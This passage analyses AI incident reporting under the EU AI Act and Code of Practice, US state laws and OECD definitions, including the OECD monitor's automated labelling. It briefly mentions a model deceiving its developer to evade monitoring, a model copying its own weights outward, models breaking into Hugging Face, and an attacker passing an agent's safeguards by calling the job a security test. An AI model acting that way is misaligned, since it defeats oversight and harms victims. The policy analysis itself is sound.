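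Legislators also separated the deadline for serious harm to health from the deadline for deaths. The medical rules allow ten days to report either a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, but the AI Act and the Code allow fifteen days for any serious harm to health. If a chatbot encourages two users to attempt suicide and only one survives, the company has five more days to report the survivor's case than the death, even if the same fault caused both.

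Medical device rules include a useful requirement that the AI Act lacks. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it by the deadline. The Code comes close on causation, where a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report, but it has no equivalent rule for doubts about whether the harm is serious.

### EU laws with the same deadline for every harm

The main EU laws on cybersecurity and data breaches each set a reporting threshold, and every incident above it follows the same schedule, whatever kind of harm it causes. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms.

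| Law | What must be reported | First deadline | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS 2 | Significant incidents at providers of essential and important services | Early warning within 24 hours of awareness | Fuller notification within 72 hours of awareness, final report within a month of that notification |
| DORA | Major computer and network incidents at financial firms | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of awareness | Intermediate report within 72 hours of the first, final report within a month of the latest intermediate report |
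| GDPR | Breaches of personal data, unless they are unlikely to put people at risk | Within 72 hours of awareness, where feasible | Further information in phases |

These laws can require faster reports partly because the first report is short. In an early warning under NIS 2, a company mainly tells the authority whether it suspects an attack and whether other countries may be affected. Companies also tend to notice failures in their own networks sooner than a model provider notices harm at, for example, a hospital that uses its model.

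Five days still seems long for reporting a theft of model weights, which happens on the provider's own computers. A thief can make many copies in that time. A 24-hour warning would be practical, since the provider would at first only need to tell the AI Office which model was stolen and whether the thief still has access.

The deadlines under NIS 2 and the GDPR may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the GDPR limit to 96 hours as part of a package of digital reforms. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that legislators passed the package's AI amendments separately and first, while the changes to the GDPR and NIS 2 remained under negotiation.

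### California and New York

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The shorter deadline therefore depends on harm that could still happen. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

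A short reporting deadline achieves little if hardly any incident qualifies. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories, three of which require actual harm. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning events such as those that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

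The remaining category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach did not reach the reporting threshold.

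The EU rules allow more time for reporting than New York's but cover far more incidents. If someone steals a copy of a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the Commission expects a report, due within five days under the Code, while the three states require none. One user's death after bad advice from a chatbot is reportable in the EU but would rarely fit any of the four American categories. For early warning, the EU's broader definition is more useful than New York's deadline, which is only a few days shorter.

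### Classifying the harm before knowing the deadline

The main objection to deadlines graded by harm is that a company must know what kind of harm occurred before it knows how long it has to report. Suppose an AI agent at a water company shuts down several pumps. After a day, nobody knows whether the pumps are beyond repair, whether an outsider manipulated the agent, or whether the lack of water contributed to a death at a nearby care home. The deadline could be two, five, ten or fifteen days, and an investigation may take longer than two.

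Arnold and Llerena make a related complaint about the American definition. Under it, the duty to report depends on whether a model deceived its developer, and establishing that often takes information that only an investigation can provide. They argue that reporting is meant to produce such information, so a law shouldn't require a company to have it first.

Defenders of the EU rules can reply that a first report may be incomplete. Article 73(5) expressly allows this, and the Commission's draft calls for an incomplete report when irreversibility is in doubt. Under Measure 9.2, a signatory records in its report what it doesn't yet know. The water company's model provider could therefore report within two days and correct the classification later.

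This is a good answer for a company that wants to comply, but permission to leave gaps in a report doesn't change which deadline applies. Apart from the draft's advice on irreversibility, companies have no instruction to use the shortest deadline that might apply. A company that wants more time can treat the event as property damage, take fifteen days, and later defend that choice as reasonable given what it knew. If cautious companies always report within two days, the AI Office will receive many reports that contain almost nothing. Companies may also fear that an early, frank report will be used against them. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

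DORA is better designed. A bank also has to classify an incident before its four-hour reporting period starts, but it must report within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, so it can't gain much time by classifying slowly. For cases where rapid reporting would interfere with containing the damage, Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report after the event or on request. They also think many events could have longer deadlines than the most severe ones.

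The Code could combine these ideas by requiring a brief notice first and keeping the longer deadlines for the fuller report. The notice could be due within, say, 72 hours of the company becoming aware of the incident, except for harm to infrastructure, where the limit would stay at two days. Companies would still have to judge whether a harm was serious, but misjudging its type would matter much less. For now, companies are safest following the shortest deadline for any harm they reasonably suspect.

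### Several reporting duties at once

The same event can start deadlines for several companies, and sometimes several for one company. In the hospital case, the hospital notices the break-in on 20 February. Assuming it falls under NIS 2, it must send an early warning to the national cybersecurity authority or response team by 21 February and a fuller notification by 23 February. It must also notify the data protection authority by 23 February because the attacker copied patient files. The chatbot company's report to the AI Office is due on 8 March, fifteen days after the early warning. The Code has no provision that counts the hospital's earlier reports as the company's own.

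The chatbot company may have other deadlines too. If the attacker had also stolen conversations from the company's servers, the company would have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority about the theft of its chatbot users' data. It would have to inform the software firm without undue delay about any stolen data it processes on the firm's behalf. The Commission also mentions overlaps with the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected products. Since September 2026, that law has required manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours if someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

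The exceptions in Article 73 reduce this duplication by limiting AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights. Paragraph 9 covers Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent duties under other EU laws, and paragraph 10 covers medical devices. If a death involves a medical triage assistant, the software firm therefore needs to file only one report, still within ten days.

The Commission's examples show what must still be reported under the AI Act when another law also requires a report. In one, software that cuts power during shortages uses a stand-in for household income and systematically disconnects poorer areas. The power cuts would be reported under NIS 2 or the directive on critical entities, which also has a 24-hour deadline, and the discrimination under Article 73 of the AI Act. In another, an insurer's software infers genetic conditions from pharmacy purchases and raises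 premiums without the customers' consent. A failure of the insurer's computers would be reported to the financial regulator under DORA, but the breach of privacy would still need a report under the AI Act.

The Commission's draft applies paragraph 9 of Article 73 too broadly. The paragraph covers only providers with equivalent reporting duties, but NIS 2 and the directive on critical entities mostly bind operators. A grid operator has to report a failure under NIS 2, while the vendor of its software may have no such duty. The draft nonetheless limits reporting under Article 73 to breaches of fundamental rights for all AI systems used in critical infrastructure. If a vendor's software caused a fatal accident, the vendor would not have to report the death to anyone under the AI Act. An earlier passage in the draft explains when such a vendor should treat a disruption as a serious incident,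 which would have little point if the vendor only had to report breaches of rights. The wording of the Act supports requiring a full report from any vendor without an equivalent duty of its own.

Other products get no reduction. Providers of AI in machinery, lifts or toys may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and the rules for that product. The Commission has promised to explain later how these duties interact.

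Article 55 has no such exceptions either, so the chatbot company may have to report a death that other authorities already know about. This duplication is easier to justify, because those authorities look at one hospital or one device and may not know which model it used.

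## How the OECD would class the same event

The OECD sorts AI events into five categories, according to whether harm has occurred and how severe it is. The categories have no legal force, so classifying an event does not start a reporting deadline. They also cover events that the EU definition in Article 3(49) leaves out, such as a short blackout or a dangerous fault that has not yet hurt anyone.

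### The five categories

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an *AI incident* as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four harms:

- (a) injury or harm to people's health;
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
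- (d) harm to property, communities or the environment.

The other four categories build on this one. The hospital's triage assistant could produce events in all five:

| Category | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | AI could plausibly lead to an AI incident | The assistant ranks a patient with a broken wrist too low, and a nurse corrects it |
| Serious AI hazard | AI could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster | A check shows that the assistant overlooks heart attacks in women, before anyone has come to harm |
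| AI incident | AI has led to one of the four harms | The patient's wrist gets worse during a six-hour wait |
| Serious AI incident | AI has led to a death or to another harm at the serious level | A woman with a heart attack dies in the waiting room |
| AI disaster | A serious AI incident disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope | During an epidemic, the assistant misdirects patients across a whole region, and its hospitals need outside help |

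Every AI disaster is also a serious AI incident, and every serious AI incident is also an AI incident. Near misses count as hazards.

### How the OECD arrived at the definitions

OECD experts began working on AI risks and incidents in 2020 and held workshops in 2022 on what an AI incident is. The participants included technology companies, banks, standards bodies and the European Commission, according to *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023). The working definition of November 2022 covered events in which an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or infringed human rights. It didn't mention critical infrastructure.

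Participants disagreed about human rights. Some wanted to focus on infringements with a legal precedent, while others warned that tangible harm from a rights violation can be hard to show. Some also doubted that countries could agree on a short definition of "harm" and suggested a process for judging each case with the people affected. The OECD chose to list types of harm instead.

In January 2023 the OECD set up an expert group on AI incidents, with Irina Orssich of the European Commission as one of its four co-chairs. The OECD's stocktaking paper, published that October, compared existing definitions from fields such as aviation, nuclear safety, medical devices and cybersecurity, and found that these fields use the same words differently. In aviation law, an incident is an occurrence other than an accident, whereas a guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards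 body, describes an accident as an incident that resulted in harm. The OECD distinguishes an "incident", which has caused harm, from a "hazard", which has not.

An earlier draft had a separate level for near misses. In an example from Perset and colleagues, a self-driving car on sale with known defects was a hazard, one that failed to stop at an intersection but hit nobody was a near miss, and one that injured someone was an incident. The experts merged hazards and near misses because they saw no objective way to decide when a hazard had come close to causing harm. This simplified the categories, but it put an event that almost killed someone in the same category as a defect that nobody has triggered.

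### Comparison with Article 3(49)

The OECD modelled its definition of *serious AI incident* on the AI Act. Its digital policy committee approved the paper on 14 March 2024, a day after the European Parliament adopted the Act. The Commission in turn seeks to align its approach with the OECD's, so a phrase's appearance in both definitions is only weak evidence that it is a good one.

| Element | Article 3(49) | OECD's serious AI incident |
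|---|---|---|
| Type of event | An incident or malfunctioning | An event, circumstance or series of events |
| Role of AI | The incident or malfunctioning is "of an AI system" | Development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems |
| Causal link | Direct or indirect | Direct or indirect |
| Health | Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Death, or serious harm to the health of a person or groups of people |
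| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | A serious violation of human rights, or a serious breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights |
| Property and surroundings | Serious harm to property or the environment | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment |

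The OECD's phrase "development, use or malfunction" settles several questions that the EU text leaves open. If a chatbot helped a poisoner, its provider couldn't argue that the event falls outside the definition because nothing malfunctioned, since Perset and Aranda count deliberate misuse and use outside a system's intended purposes as "use". "Development" covers harm before release, and they give the example of a company that infringes copyright by training a model on protected material. It is uncertain whether the Act covers harm at that stage.

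A "series of events" can include many small harms that add up to a serious one. If a chatbot's bad advice about food storage made a million people briefly ill, a country could therefore treat those illnesses as one serious AI incident, though the OECD doesn't specify how many cases that takes. The phrase "one or more AI systems" covers harm caused by several systems interacting, including AI agents.

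The OECD requires a rights violation to be serious, which the Act does not. But unlike the Commission's draft guidance, the OECD doesn't require the violation to be on a large scale. If the police jail one innocent man because of a false facial recognition match, a country using the OECD's definition could class that as a serious AI incident, while the draft might exclude it.

Unlike the EU definition, the OECD's explicitly lists labour and intellectual property rights. The practical difference may be small, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects intellectual property and fair working conditions. But under the EU definition, a company could dispute whether a particular copyright or employment rule exists "to protect fundamental rights", an objection it couldn't raise under the OECD's.

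Harm to communities has no counterpart in the Act. Perset and Aranda use it partly for damage to democratic processes, which they place under (d), or under (b) in countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure. They don't discuss how this choice can affect whether an event counts as serious, since only (b) requires the disruption to be irreversible. If AI-generated messages sent thousands of voters to the wrong polling stations and the authorities reran the vote, the event could be a serious AI incident in a country that uses (d) but not in one that uses (b).

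Financial loss is easier to classify under the OECD's definitions than under the Act, because the OECD counts financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property. A payment that an AI agent makes to a fraudster is therefore an AI incident.

Both definitions of a serious incident require infrastructure disruption to be "serious and irreversible", so short but severe failures are hard to classify under either. Under the OECD's definitions, an event that fails this test can still be an ordinary AI incident, but the AI Act has no lower category that companies must report.

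The theft of model weights is harder to classify. If a model copies itself to an outside server, its own behaviour causes the loss, which is harm to the company's property. If a human thief copies the weights, the AI is the target rather than the cause. Perset and colleagues nevertheless placed attacks on AI systems, such as data breaches and poisoned training data, under "AI incidents". Even on a narrower reading, the theft of a powerful model would be a serious AI hazard, because the thief could use the model to cause serious harm.

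The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act defined a serious incident as one that "leads, might have led or might lead" to death, serious damage or irreversible disruption. Many of the OECD's serious AI hazards would have been reportable under that wording, but legislators removed it from the final Act.

### What "serious" means

Perset and Aranda call the seriousness of an incident "highly context-dependent" and leave each jurisdiction free to define it. They set no minimum number of victims, length of hospital stay or sum of money, so a company can't use the OECD paper to decide whether a hand that is numb for a week counts as serious harm.

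The OECD gives its reasons in the stocktaking paper. Severity levels without numbers may be vague and subjective, while numerical thresholds can be arbitrary and hard to compare between countries. A threshold in US dollars, for example, might need adjusting for each country. Governments may also weigh harms differently. The OECD wanted a definition that governments could fit into their own laws and use for both voluntary and mandatory reporting.

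The same financial loss can vary in severity, since $100,000 could close a small firm in a poor country and go almost unnoticed at a bank in a rich one. But deaths, nights in hospital and hours without electricity can be compared without converting currencies. International agreement on severity is also possible, since the nuclear industry has a common seven-level scale. Agreement is easier there because the scale covers a much narrower range of events.

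National figures are hard to compare because each country sets its own threshold for a serious case. Suppose that in each of two countries, AI systems cause 200 injuries that require one night in hospital and ten that are permanent. If the first country treats any hospital stay as serious and the second counts only permanent injuries, the first will record 210 serious cases and the second ten. A reader might conclude that AI was 21 times as dangerous in the first country.

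In 2023, Perset and colleagues listed appropriate thresholds as a possible next step. The 2024 paper left them for further discussion. In 2025, the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* set out 29 reporting criteria and again let countries tailor their responses to domestic law.

Classifying a hazard also requires judging how likely the harm is. The stocktaking paper suggested reserving "serious hazard" for cases with a high probability of a serious incident. The final definition requires only that a serious incident "could plausibly" follow. A one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe and a one-in-three chance of a death may both qualify.

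### Where an incident becomes a disaster

The OECD adapted its definition of an AI disaster from those of the UN's disaster risk office and the Red Cross. The event must disrupt the functioning of a community or society and may "test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources". It can be local and brief or widespread and long-lasting.

This criterion depends on the affected community's resources as well as on the damage. If a faulty AI system contaminates the drinking water of an island with 3,000 inhabitants and one small clinic, 200 sick people could overwhelm the clinic. The hospitals of a large city could probably treat the same number without outside help. The criterion makes sense for emergency planners, who need to know where to send aid. It is less useful for comparing AI systems, since the same fault could be a disaster in one place and not in another. The word "test"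 also makes the threshold low, because almost any large emergency tests a community.

Under the OECD's definitions, a fault that could black out a region for a week counts as a serious AI hazard more easily than the blackout itself counts as an AI disaster. A disaster must first be a serious AI incident. If the grid recovers fully, the disruption is reversible and fails the test in (b), however badly the region coped. The blackout could still qualify through a death or serious harm to the community, and after a week there would probably be both. For serious hazards, the OECD lists the disruption of a community as a separate, fifth harm, so the fault qualifies on that ground alone.

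### How the monitor finds and labels events

The OECD also runs a public database of AI incidents and hazards, which it launched in 2023. It fills the database automatically from the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process used since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a news-tracking company, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor retrieves events tagged with AI-related concepts such as machine learning, self-driving cars or facial recognition.
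2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and filters out those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, then classes the rest as AI incidents, AI hazards or unrelated.
3. The same models class the individual articles, and the majority decides. If the summary suggests an incident but two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and adds labels such as country, industry, type of harm and severity. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by the outlets' rank in their own countries.
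5. The software looks for the ten most similar summaries already in the database. The o3-mini model decides whether the new event belongs with one of them or needs a new entry.

The process runs daily and covers events from one to four days earlier. The monitor adds articles to an entry for up to four days, but the models write the summary and labels when they create the entry. If a newspaper corrects its story a week later, the original label may remain.

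The harm labels are death, injury, psychological harm, economic or property damage, damage to reputation, harm to the environment, harm to the public interest and breaches of rights. They don't exactly match the four harms in the definition, and the severity levels match it even less. The OECD's *Event Registry data*, a note on the method used before November 2024, lists four levels: death, serious physical injury, any other harm, and hazard. The permanent loss of a country's tax records and an insult would both count as "any other harm", and so have the same severity.

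The monitor also has no separate class for serious AI incidents or AI disasters, so its database doesn't show how many serious AI incidents occurred last year.

### What the counts measure

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 incidents and hazards when its newest entry was from 10 November 2026. The total was about 19,533 on 1 December and about 19,660 on 5 December. That is an increase of about 725 in 25 days, or 29 a day. The method page gives an average of about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another, and only the higher figure fits the recent growth.

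The total includes both actual and potential harms. One OECD entry of 5 December records a warning by Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, that AI could lead to human extinction. The monitor classes it as a hazard, with "Physical (death)" as the type of harm. A user who searched for deaths without excluding hazards would find this warning listed among actual deaths.

Entries also differ enormously in scale. One covers Brazil's losses from AI-enabled fraud, estimated at up to 57.8 billion reais a year. Another covers a single South Korean pupil who cheated in his exams with a hidden camera and AI. Each adds one to the total, so the total doesn't measure how many people AI has harmed or how badly.

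A rising incident count doesn't prove that AI is becoming more dangerous. The OECD notes on the monitor's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even as they attract more media attention. Measuring danger would require dividing the number of incidents by how much people use AI, and the number of news stories is a poor substitute for AI use.

### Known distortions

The monitor can only find what journalists write about. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some receive a growing share of coverage, some a declining share, and some only intermittent attention. A theme's share may fall because the harm has become rarer or because editors have lost interest in it.

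*Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026), a study of 3,494 of the monitor's records, found an average of 12.0 incidents a month before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 95.9 afterwards. The study reports this as a 4.6-fold increase, but the two averages imply an eightfold one. AI use and newspaper coverage of AI both grew sharply after the release, so the figures don't show how much each contributed to the rise.

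Language and geography also affect which incidents the monitor records. In the same study, 48 percent of incidents occurred in the United States, which may partly reflect the size of the American press. The monitor's earlier method relied on English-language articles. Coverage has improved, with recent entries from countries such as Hungary, Türkiye and Viet Nam, but gaps are likely to remain. The AI Incident Database (2026) has gaps too, even though it has human editors. It added 109 entries between February and April, and much of that work went into finding incidents it had missed earlier, especially in media outside the English-speaking world.

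Duplicate entries inflate the count. On 4 December the OECD listed the same fall in the price of Bitcoin twice, once as a "market crash" and once as a "sell-off". The OECD also warns that the monitor is likely to treat articles that appear after the four-day window as a separate event, so a trial or an anniversary can produce a new entry for an old harm. One entry from November 2026 concerns pupils who, according to its summary, cheated with smart glasses in 2023.

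The software can also merge unrelated events. An OECD entry of 1 December combines a British test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network, with a real cyberattack on the Canadian government. The attack also has its own entry that day. The combined entry is labelled an AI incident with "realized harm", but its explanation refers only to the test, in which no real company lost anything. Under the OECD's definitions, the test was at most a hazard.

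Other labels are wrong in similar ways. In Taiwan, bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a fraudster who used AI-generated pictures. The monitor classes this as an incident, although its entry records that he lost nothing. It also classes 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as a violation of labour rights, without identifying any law the airline broke. The monitor can also understate harm. Its entry about Hyderabad describes significant financial fraud by hackers using AI agents, but classes the event as a hazard on the grounds that no harm has occurred.

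In the OECD's own test, its earlier software found 90 percent of the incidents, and 89 percent of the events it flagged were incidents. It scored lower on describing them, with 76 percent for severity and 57 percent for the type of harm. The OECD gives no such figures for the current models, and it doesn't independently verify the news reports. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, so replacing them might remove some of the errors.

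The largest distortion is probably the omission of harm that never reaches the news. The OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that media and academic reports are likely to contain only a small subset of incidents, since many never become public. Some harms are also much easier to notice than others. A crash involving a self-driving car has witnesses, but a woman rejected by a biased recruitment tool usually receives only a rejection email.

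Reports from victims and companies would fill part of this gap. In 2023, the OECD announced plans for open submissions, which it describes as still in development. It also wants to add court rulings and decisions by regulators.

Despite these faults, the monitor is useful to companies that have signed the Code, because Measure 9.1 requires them to check sources such as incident databases. An entry can alert a company to a harm it didn't know about. The company should then read the underlying articles and apply Article 3(49) itself rather than rely on the monitor's label.

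### Three events under both systems

The EU results below assume that each event involves a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

| Event | OECD | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool rejects all 30 women who apply for a job | AI incident, probably serious | Serious incident on the Act's wording, less certain under the Commission's draft |
| Testers find that an unreleased model can guide a beginner through making a deadly virus | Serious AI hazard | Not a serious incident |
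| An AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers for nine hours, and nobody is hurt | AI incident, but probably not serious | Not a serious incident |

The hiring tool breaches laws against sex discrimination, so it falls under (c) in both systems. The OECD definition leaves open whether the violation is serious, but most countries would probably decide that excluding every woman is. In the EU, the event may not meet the draft's condition of large scale, since there were only 30 applicants. If the employer had discovered the bias in a trial before rejecting anyone, the OECD would call it a hazard, and the EU rules would not require an incident report.

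The two systems differ most on the virus case. The model hasn't harmed anyone, and nobody has stolen it, so neither Article 3(49) nor the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches applies. A signatory would still have to consider the finding in its risk assessment. The OECD's definition of a hazard covers the case because developing such a model could plausibly lead to deaths. The company might reply that this is no longer plausible if it never releases the model or removes the ability first. The OECD has no rule for how much protection ends a hazard, so a cautious reviewer would keep the label at least until someone had tested the safeguards.

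In the hospital example, staff switched to paper records and the computers came back with all their data. The failure disrupted critical infrastructure, which is enough for the OECD to class it as an AI incident. It isn't serious under (b) in either system because the disruption was reversible. If a delayed operation had caused a patient's death, the event would be serious in both. If a criminal had used the agent to break in, the Commission might expect a report of a serious cybersecurity breach even if no patient was harmed.

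## What the report records

A signatory's report on a serious incident covers nine items, which Samwald and colleagues list in Measure 9.2 of the Code. The first seven belong in the initial report, and the other two can follow later. For the hospital break-in of February 2027, in which a criminal's AI agent copied and locked patient files, the chatbot company might write:

| Item | Possible entry | When |
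|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | 20 to 21 February 2027 | Initial report |
| 2. Harm, and the victim or affected group | Copied and locked patient files at one hospital | Initial report |
| 3. Chain of events | The attacker gave the agent a stolen password, and it searched the network for patient files | Initial report |
| 4. Model involved | Name and version of the model | Initial report |
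| 5. Material on the model's involvement | The hospital's logs and the attacker's account history | Initial report |
| 6. The company's response | It closed the account and is building a filter for similar requests | Initial report |
| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Warn other hospitals about the method | Initial report |
| 8. Root cause analysis | The attacker described the job as a security test, and the safeguards let it through | By the final report |
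| 9. Patterns from monitoring | The company blocked three similar attempts in January | By the final report |

The chain of events describes what people and machines did. The root cause analysis, which is much harder, has to explain why the model produced the outputs that led to the harm, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A company can recover the prompts if it kept them, but it often can't explain why its model accepted one disguised request and refused another. Signatories report "to the best of their knowledge" and record what they don't yet know, so "cause still unclear" is an acceptable entry at first.

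The deadlines in Measure 9.3 run from the day the company learned of its model's involvement, but the nine items on the list don't include that date. A report on the break-in that arrived on 8 March would therefore look late unless the company added the date it first heard from the hospital's consultants.

A signatory may redact a report only as far as other EU law requires. It can remove patients' names, for instance, but would struggle to justify leaving out its own trade secrets, since EU law doesn't generally forbid a company from sharing them with a regulator. It must keep its documentation for at least five years. Smaller companies may be exempt from some of the Code's reporting commitments.

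### The Commission's template

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes a set of fields in line with Commitment 9, which providers can use to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c). The Commission issued the template in PDF and Word and said it would promote consistent and transparent reporting, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

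The law firm act legal lists the same nine items in its account of the template. Most of them call for a description, which suits free text better than fixed choices. The firm mentions no severity grade, and Measure 9.2 doesn't require one. The Code expects more detail in reports on more severe incidents, so a company has to judge severity but doesn't have to report its judgement. The firm also writes that one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which suggests that the template lacks one.

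The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), is quite different. The provider ticks the type of harm on a list of eight, which includes death, harm to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider also estimates the number of users affected and names any other law under which it has already reported the incident. This form has no severity grade either.

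Two fields on this form would also be useful for models. One records when the "manufacturer" became aware that the incident was reportable, so the authority can check whether the report was on time. The other lets the provider mark its final report as "non-reportable incident" and explain why, so a company that reports on suspicion can close the case if the suspicion proves wrong. The fields for serial and batch numbers fit AI badly. Together with the word "manufacturer", they suggest that the Commission adapted a form for physical products, probably medical devices.

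### The OECD's 29 criteria

The OECD built its common reporting framework of early 2025 from 88 criteria in four sources: the AI Incident Database and the OECD's own classification of AI systems, product recalls portal and incident monitor. It kept ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 that supplied further detail. Seven of the 29 are mandatory.

| Group | Criteria | Mandatory |
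|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata (9) | Title, description, how the AI relates to the incident, submitter, date, country, supporting material, name and version of the system, developer or deployer | Title, description, relation to the incident, submitter, supporting material |
| Harm details (4) | Severity, type of harm, figures on the harm, unintended or wrongful use | Severity, type of harm |
| People and planet (3) | Affected stakeholders, impact on human rights, relevant OECD AI principles | None |
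| Economic context (4) | Industry, business function, critical infrastructure, breadth of deployment | None |
| Data and input (1) | Link to the training data | None |
| AI model (3) | Link to the model, usage rights, interaction of several AI systems | None |
| Task and output (2) | Task of the system, level of autonomy | None |
| Other information (3) | Actions taken, steps to reproduce the incident, anything else | None |

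Surprisingly, the date, the country and the name of the AI system are optional. A report that an unnamed chatbot hurt someone, with no date or place, could be valid. The OECD wanted anyone to be able to report, including victims who may not know which system was involved, and it allows national authorities to make more criteria mandatory. But without a date or product name, a report is very hard to match with others about the same event.

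For severity, the submitter chooses from the OECD's five categories or "other". Without thresholds, a patient and the software firm could grade the same injury differently. The types of harm are:

- physical;
- psychological;
- reputational;
- economic or property;
- environmental;
- public interest or critical infrastructure;
- human or fundamental rights;
- other.

Submitters can select several answers for both criteria. Death appears only among the optional figures, with injuries, economic losses and compensation, and is not a separate type of harm. In a database with only the mandatory fields, a fatal crash and a crash in which someone lost a leg could both appear as a "serious incident" with "physical" harm.

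The field on the AI's relation to the incident has six standard answers. Three describe direct involvement: the AI was the main cause, it contributed, or it failed to act, as when fraud detection software misses a suspicious payment. The other three describe indirect involvement: overreliance and intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. Because overreliance and intentional misuse share one answer, it would cover both a doctor who trusts an AI's wrong diagnosis and a person who uses facial recognition to spy on others. These cases call for different remedies, but only the optional fields would distinguish them.

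### Where the two formats match

| Information | Measure 9.2 | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end dates | Date of first known occurrence, optional |
| Course of events | Chain of events | Description, mandatory |
| Harm | Description | Type from a list, mandatory; figures optional |
| People affected | Victim or affected group | Stakeholder groups from a list, optional |
| Technology | Model | Name and version of the system, optional |
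| Evidence | Description of the material available | Supporting material, mandatory |
| Response | Measures taken and planned | Actions taken, optional |
| Cause | Root cause analysis with inputs and outputs | Relation to the incident, mandatory; short notes on model and training data, optional |
| Failed safeguards | Part of the root cause analysis | No field |
| Advice to authorities | Recommendations | No field |
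| Connected events | Patterns, including near misses | No field, but a near miss can have its own report as a hazard |
| Severity | No grade | Five categories, mandatory |
| Place and sector | No item | Country, industry and business function, optional |
| Use of the system | No item | Task, autonomy and breadth of deployment, optional |

Both formats record what happened, who was harmed and what the company did about it. The EU report covers causes in more detail because only the provider writes it, and only the provider has the logs. The OECD acknowledges that authorities may want to ask for more from "specific actors with privileged access". Its own format instead collects more about the setting, which makes it possible to count incidents in banking or compare fully autonomous systems with ones that a person supervises. Doing the same with the EU report's nine free-text items would require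 reading each report.

Most EU reports would be easy to convert into the OECD format. A death becomes physical harm, an infringement of fundamental rights has its own type, and damage to property becomes economic harm. A theft of model weights has no obvious type and would probably go under economic harm or "other". Converting OECD reports into the EU format is harder, because a report that lists only "physical" harm doesn't show whether someone died, so an EU authority couldn't tell whether the ten-day or the fifteen-day deadline applied.

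### Who can read an EU report

Under the Code's recitals, the authorities must treat a report according to Article 78 of the Act, which obliges the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. They may still warn each other about dangers and share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement.

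The Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish reports on models. A journalist could request one under the EU's rules on access to documents, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Article 78 binds the authorities and doesn't stop the company or the victim from speaking publicly. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company published an account and informed the AI Office, as Bastians and Herbosch note.

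The AI Office has no set route for passing data to the OECD's monitor or any other shared database. The European Commission (2025) seeks alignment with the OECD in its draft guidance, but this doesn't oblige anyone to hand over data. The OECD expects countries to share information, subject to privacy, intellectual property and security laws.

The AI Office could publish totals by type of harm without revealing secrets. It already discusses incidents in general terms. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Office gave a stocktaking that covered incidents to the AI Act Advisory Forum, which has members from business and civil society. Summaries of individual cases would be harder to anonymise. Only a few companies provide models with systemic risk, so a summary such as "a coding agent broke into a software registry in May" might be enough to identify one of them.

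For now, an event will usually reach the OECD's monitor through the news. Once the OECD accepts open submissions, a provider could also submit its own account. But the OECD's standard fields have no place for the most useful parts of an EU report, those on the failed safeguards and the root cause, except as additional information.

### What the no-admission statement protects

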